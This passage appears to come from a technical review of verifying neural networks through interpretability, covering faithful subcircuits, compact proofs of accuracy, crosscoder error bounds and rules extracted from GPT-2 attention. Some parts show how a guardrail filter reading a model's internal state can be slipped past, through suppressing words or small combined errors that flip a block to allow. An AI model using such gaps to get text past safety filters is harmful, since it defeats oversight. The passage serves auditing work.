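Their second guarantee keeps the input image fixed and covers any patched values that the components outside the subcircuit could have for nearby images. Of the subcircuits found with zero or average values, between 33% and 63% passed this test, depending on the network and method. All the subcircuits found by the search with a verifier passed again, but for everyday objects the search kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes.

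This guarantee is weak when the nearby images are almost identical to the original. If the only permitted image were the original, the components outside the subcircuit would keep their usual values, and even an empty subcircuit would pass. Consistent with this, the average subcircuit size in the digit results falls from 23.2 neurons when pixels can change by 0.05 to 11.3 when they can change by 0.005.

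### The smallest subcircuit may not be unique

A subcircuit can contain unnecessary components even when none of them can be removed on its own. Hadad and colleagues give an example built from XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. Its components include one that computes x₂, two that compute x₁, and one that computes x₁ XOR x₂.

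The first three components together give x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. The pair x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ also gives x₂. This pair shares no component with the single component that computes x₂, yet both reproduce the network exactly and neither contains anything unnecessary. A faithful subcircuit therefore shows one way to obtain the network's outputs, but there may be others.

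If adding components can never break faithfulness, the search provably leaves no removable group of components. Combining the two guarantees ensures that adding components never breaks faithfulness, under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of component values from two permitted images must also occur for some single permitted image. Real networks will often violate this condition, since components that process the same image tend to vary together.

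### Understanding a model to shorten a proof

A different approach uses an explanation of the model to prove something about the model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no ReLU layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

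The transformers solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and then copying the number that gets the most attention. The attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number.

A proof here consists of a calculation that yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy and an argument that the calculation is valid for any weights. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences.

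A shorter version relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, made from at most three of the numbers in the original sequence, it must also be right on the original, so the calculation only has to consider combinations of three numbers. Even shorter versions consider two at a time, using the fact that small numbers get little attention. They group these numbers together and assume the worst about their effect.

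| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without correcting for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how loose a crude worst-case bound can be. Suppose a score is the sum of −y and y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that minimizes each term separately gives a lower bound of −10, because it sets y to 10 in the first term and 0 in the second. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving most of the shared part into one term.

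The results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs, since going from the first row to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. But even 95.3% would be too low for a specification that must hold on every input.

### Small errors without a pattern

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that explanations leave out small effects that look like noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

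The gap arises because real errors partly cancel. If 32 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.06, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 0.32. The next multiplication can widen the gap again. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. They suggest that researchers might in future settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case errors. Such guarantees would be a much weaker basis for certification.

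### Later compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation of how the networks work to build an idealized version of each one. For each input, they then compared the margin by which the idealized network scores the right answer above the others with the most that the real network's scores could shift that margin. If the margin is larger, the real network must also be right on that input.

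This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was 0% for roughly half of all 100 networks, and many of those worked differently from the explanation. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed nothing for any of them. An auditor can therefore treat a failed proof as a possible sign that the explanation is wrong, although a proof can also fail because the bounds are too crude.

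ReLU layers are harder to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 ReLUs approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. Their short proof gives upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the approximation's relative error, but the actual error is 3% to 5%.

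People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any source, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a separate model that describes the activity in many layers of a network using one shared list of features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

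error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.40 after four. After twelve it is about 2,657.

The experiments used small language models that write children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer but useless for the full model. Training the crosscoder to rely on one main feature per neuron reduced one source of error and made the crosscoder easier to analyze, but it does not yet give a useful guarantee for the full model. In one layer, keeping only each neuron's main feature preserved 63% of the performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

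### Programs and rules from subcircuits

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, convert whole small networks into Python programs. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state between items:

1. It trains the smallest network it can find that solves the task, then rewrites the weights in a simpler form and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number.
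2. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 × 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so the network may be storing whole numbers.
3. It makes a table of how these numbers change with each new item and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which represent the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve when asked to write a program from examples.

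For an audit, the result is approximate. A task counts as solved if the program is 100% accurate on it, which doesn't prove that the program and the network agree on every possible list. The rounding might make the program more reliable than the network, for example on lists much longer than those in training. That is a good reason to deploy the program, but then the auditor should check the program rather than the network.

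Rules extracted from transformers are less exact. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe when particular features in GPT-2 small's attention heads become active. Under one rule, a feature is active at the word "then" if "If" came earlier. Absence rules describe words that suppress a feature, and counting rules depend on which of two patterns occurs more often. About 100 rules of the first kind describe most features well, but the fit is worse in later layers.

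These rules are approximate, and the test is fairly easy because it omits borderline cases. For each feature, the rules only have to distinguish texts that activate it most strongly from texts that don't activate it at all. Absence rules, which the researchers found for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer, could still be valuable to an auditor. A word that suppresses a feature could let text get past a filter that relies on that feature, and an auditor would not find the word by looking at texts that activate the feature.

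### From the subcircuit to the model

Suppose an auditor has proved that the exact rules for a subcircuit meet a specification. The proof certifies the whole model only if the inputs that reach the subcircuit stay in the range the proof covers and the rest of the model has too little influence to change the decision.

For example, the two-input filter could be a subcircuit of a larger model. Earlier layers compute x₁ and x₂ from the prompt, and other units also contribute to the final score. The filter's exact rules prove that its score is at least 0.3 whenever both inputs are at least 0.7. Suppose a dangerous prompt should produce inputs of 0.7, but the earlier layers compute slightly lower values and the other units slightly reduce the final score.

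| Case | Inputs | Filter's score | Outside contribution | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the proof | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Block |
| Inputs too low | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Block |
| Outside contribution | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.15 | Block |
| Both | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Allow |

Neither change alone alters the decision, but the two together reverse it. The rules are still correct in every row. An outside contribution of −0.15 could come from 30 units that each contribute −0.005, and a tester who removed these units one at a time would probably dismiss them as irrelevant.

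An error of e in each input changes the filter's score by at most 4e, as shown in the section on flight control. If r is the largest amount by which the outside units can lower the score, the decision is safe whenever

4e + r < 0.3.

With e = 0.05, r must be below 0.1. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of test when they compare an idealized network's margin with its distance from the real network.

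The hard part is proving limits on e and r. Hadad and colleagues came closest in an experiment on 50 digit images that let the input and the patched values vary together. But their verifier had to analyze the full network, and an auditor with such a verifier could use it to check the specification on the full network directly. The subcircuit would save work only if the auditor could reuse one proof of agreement for many specifications, or if people needed to read the rules.

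No current method provides useful bounds on e and r for a large language model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for combining explanations of a model's parts, but the numerical bounds would still have to come from another source.

A developer could remove r by designing the system so that the subcircuit alone makes the decision. The subcircuit would then be a guardrail classifier that reads the model's internal state, and the auditor would still need to show that every dangerous prompt gives it inputs in the range where the rules output "block".
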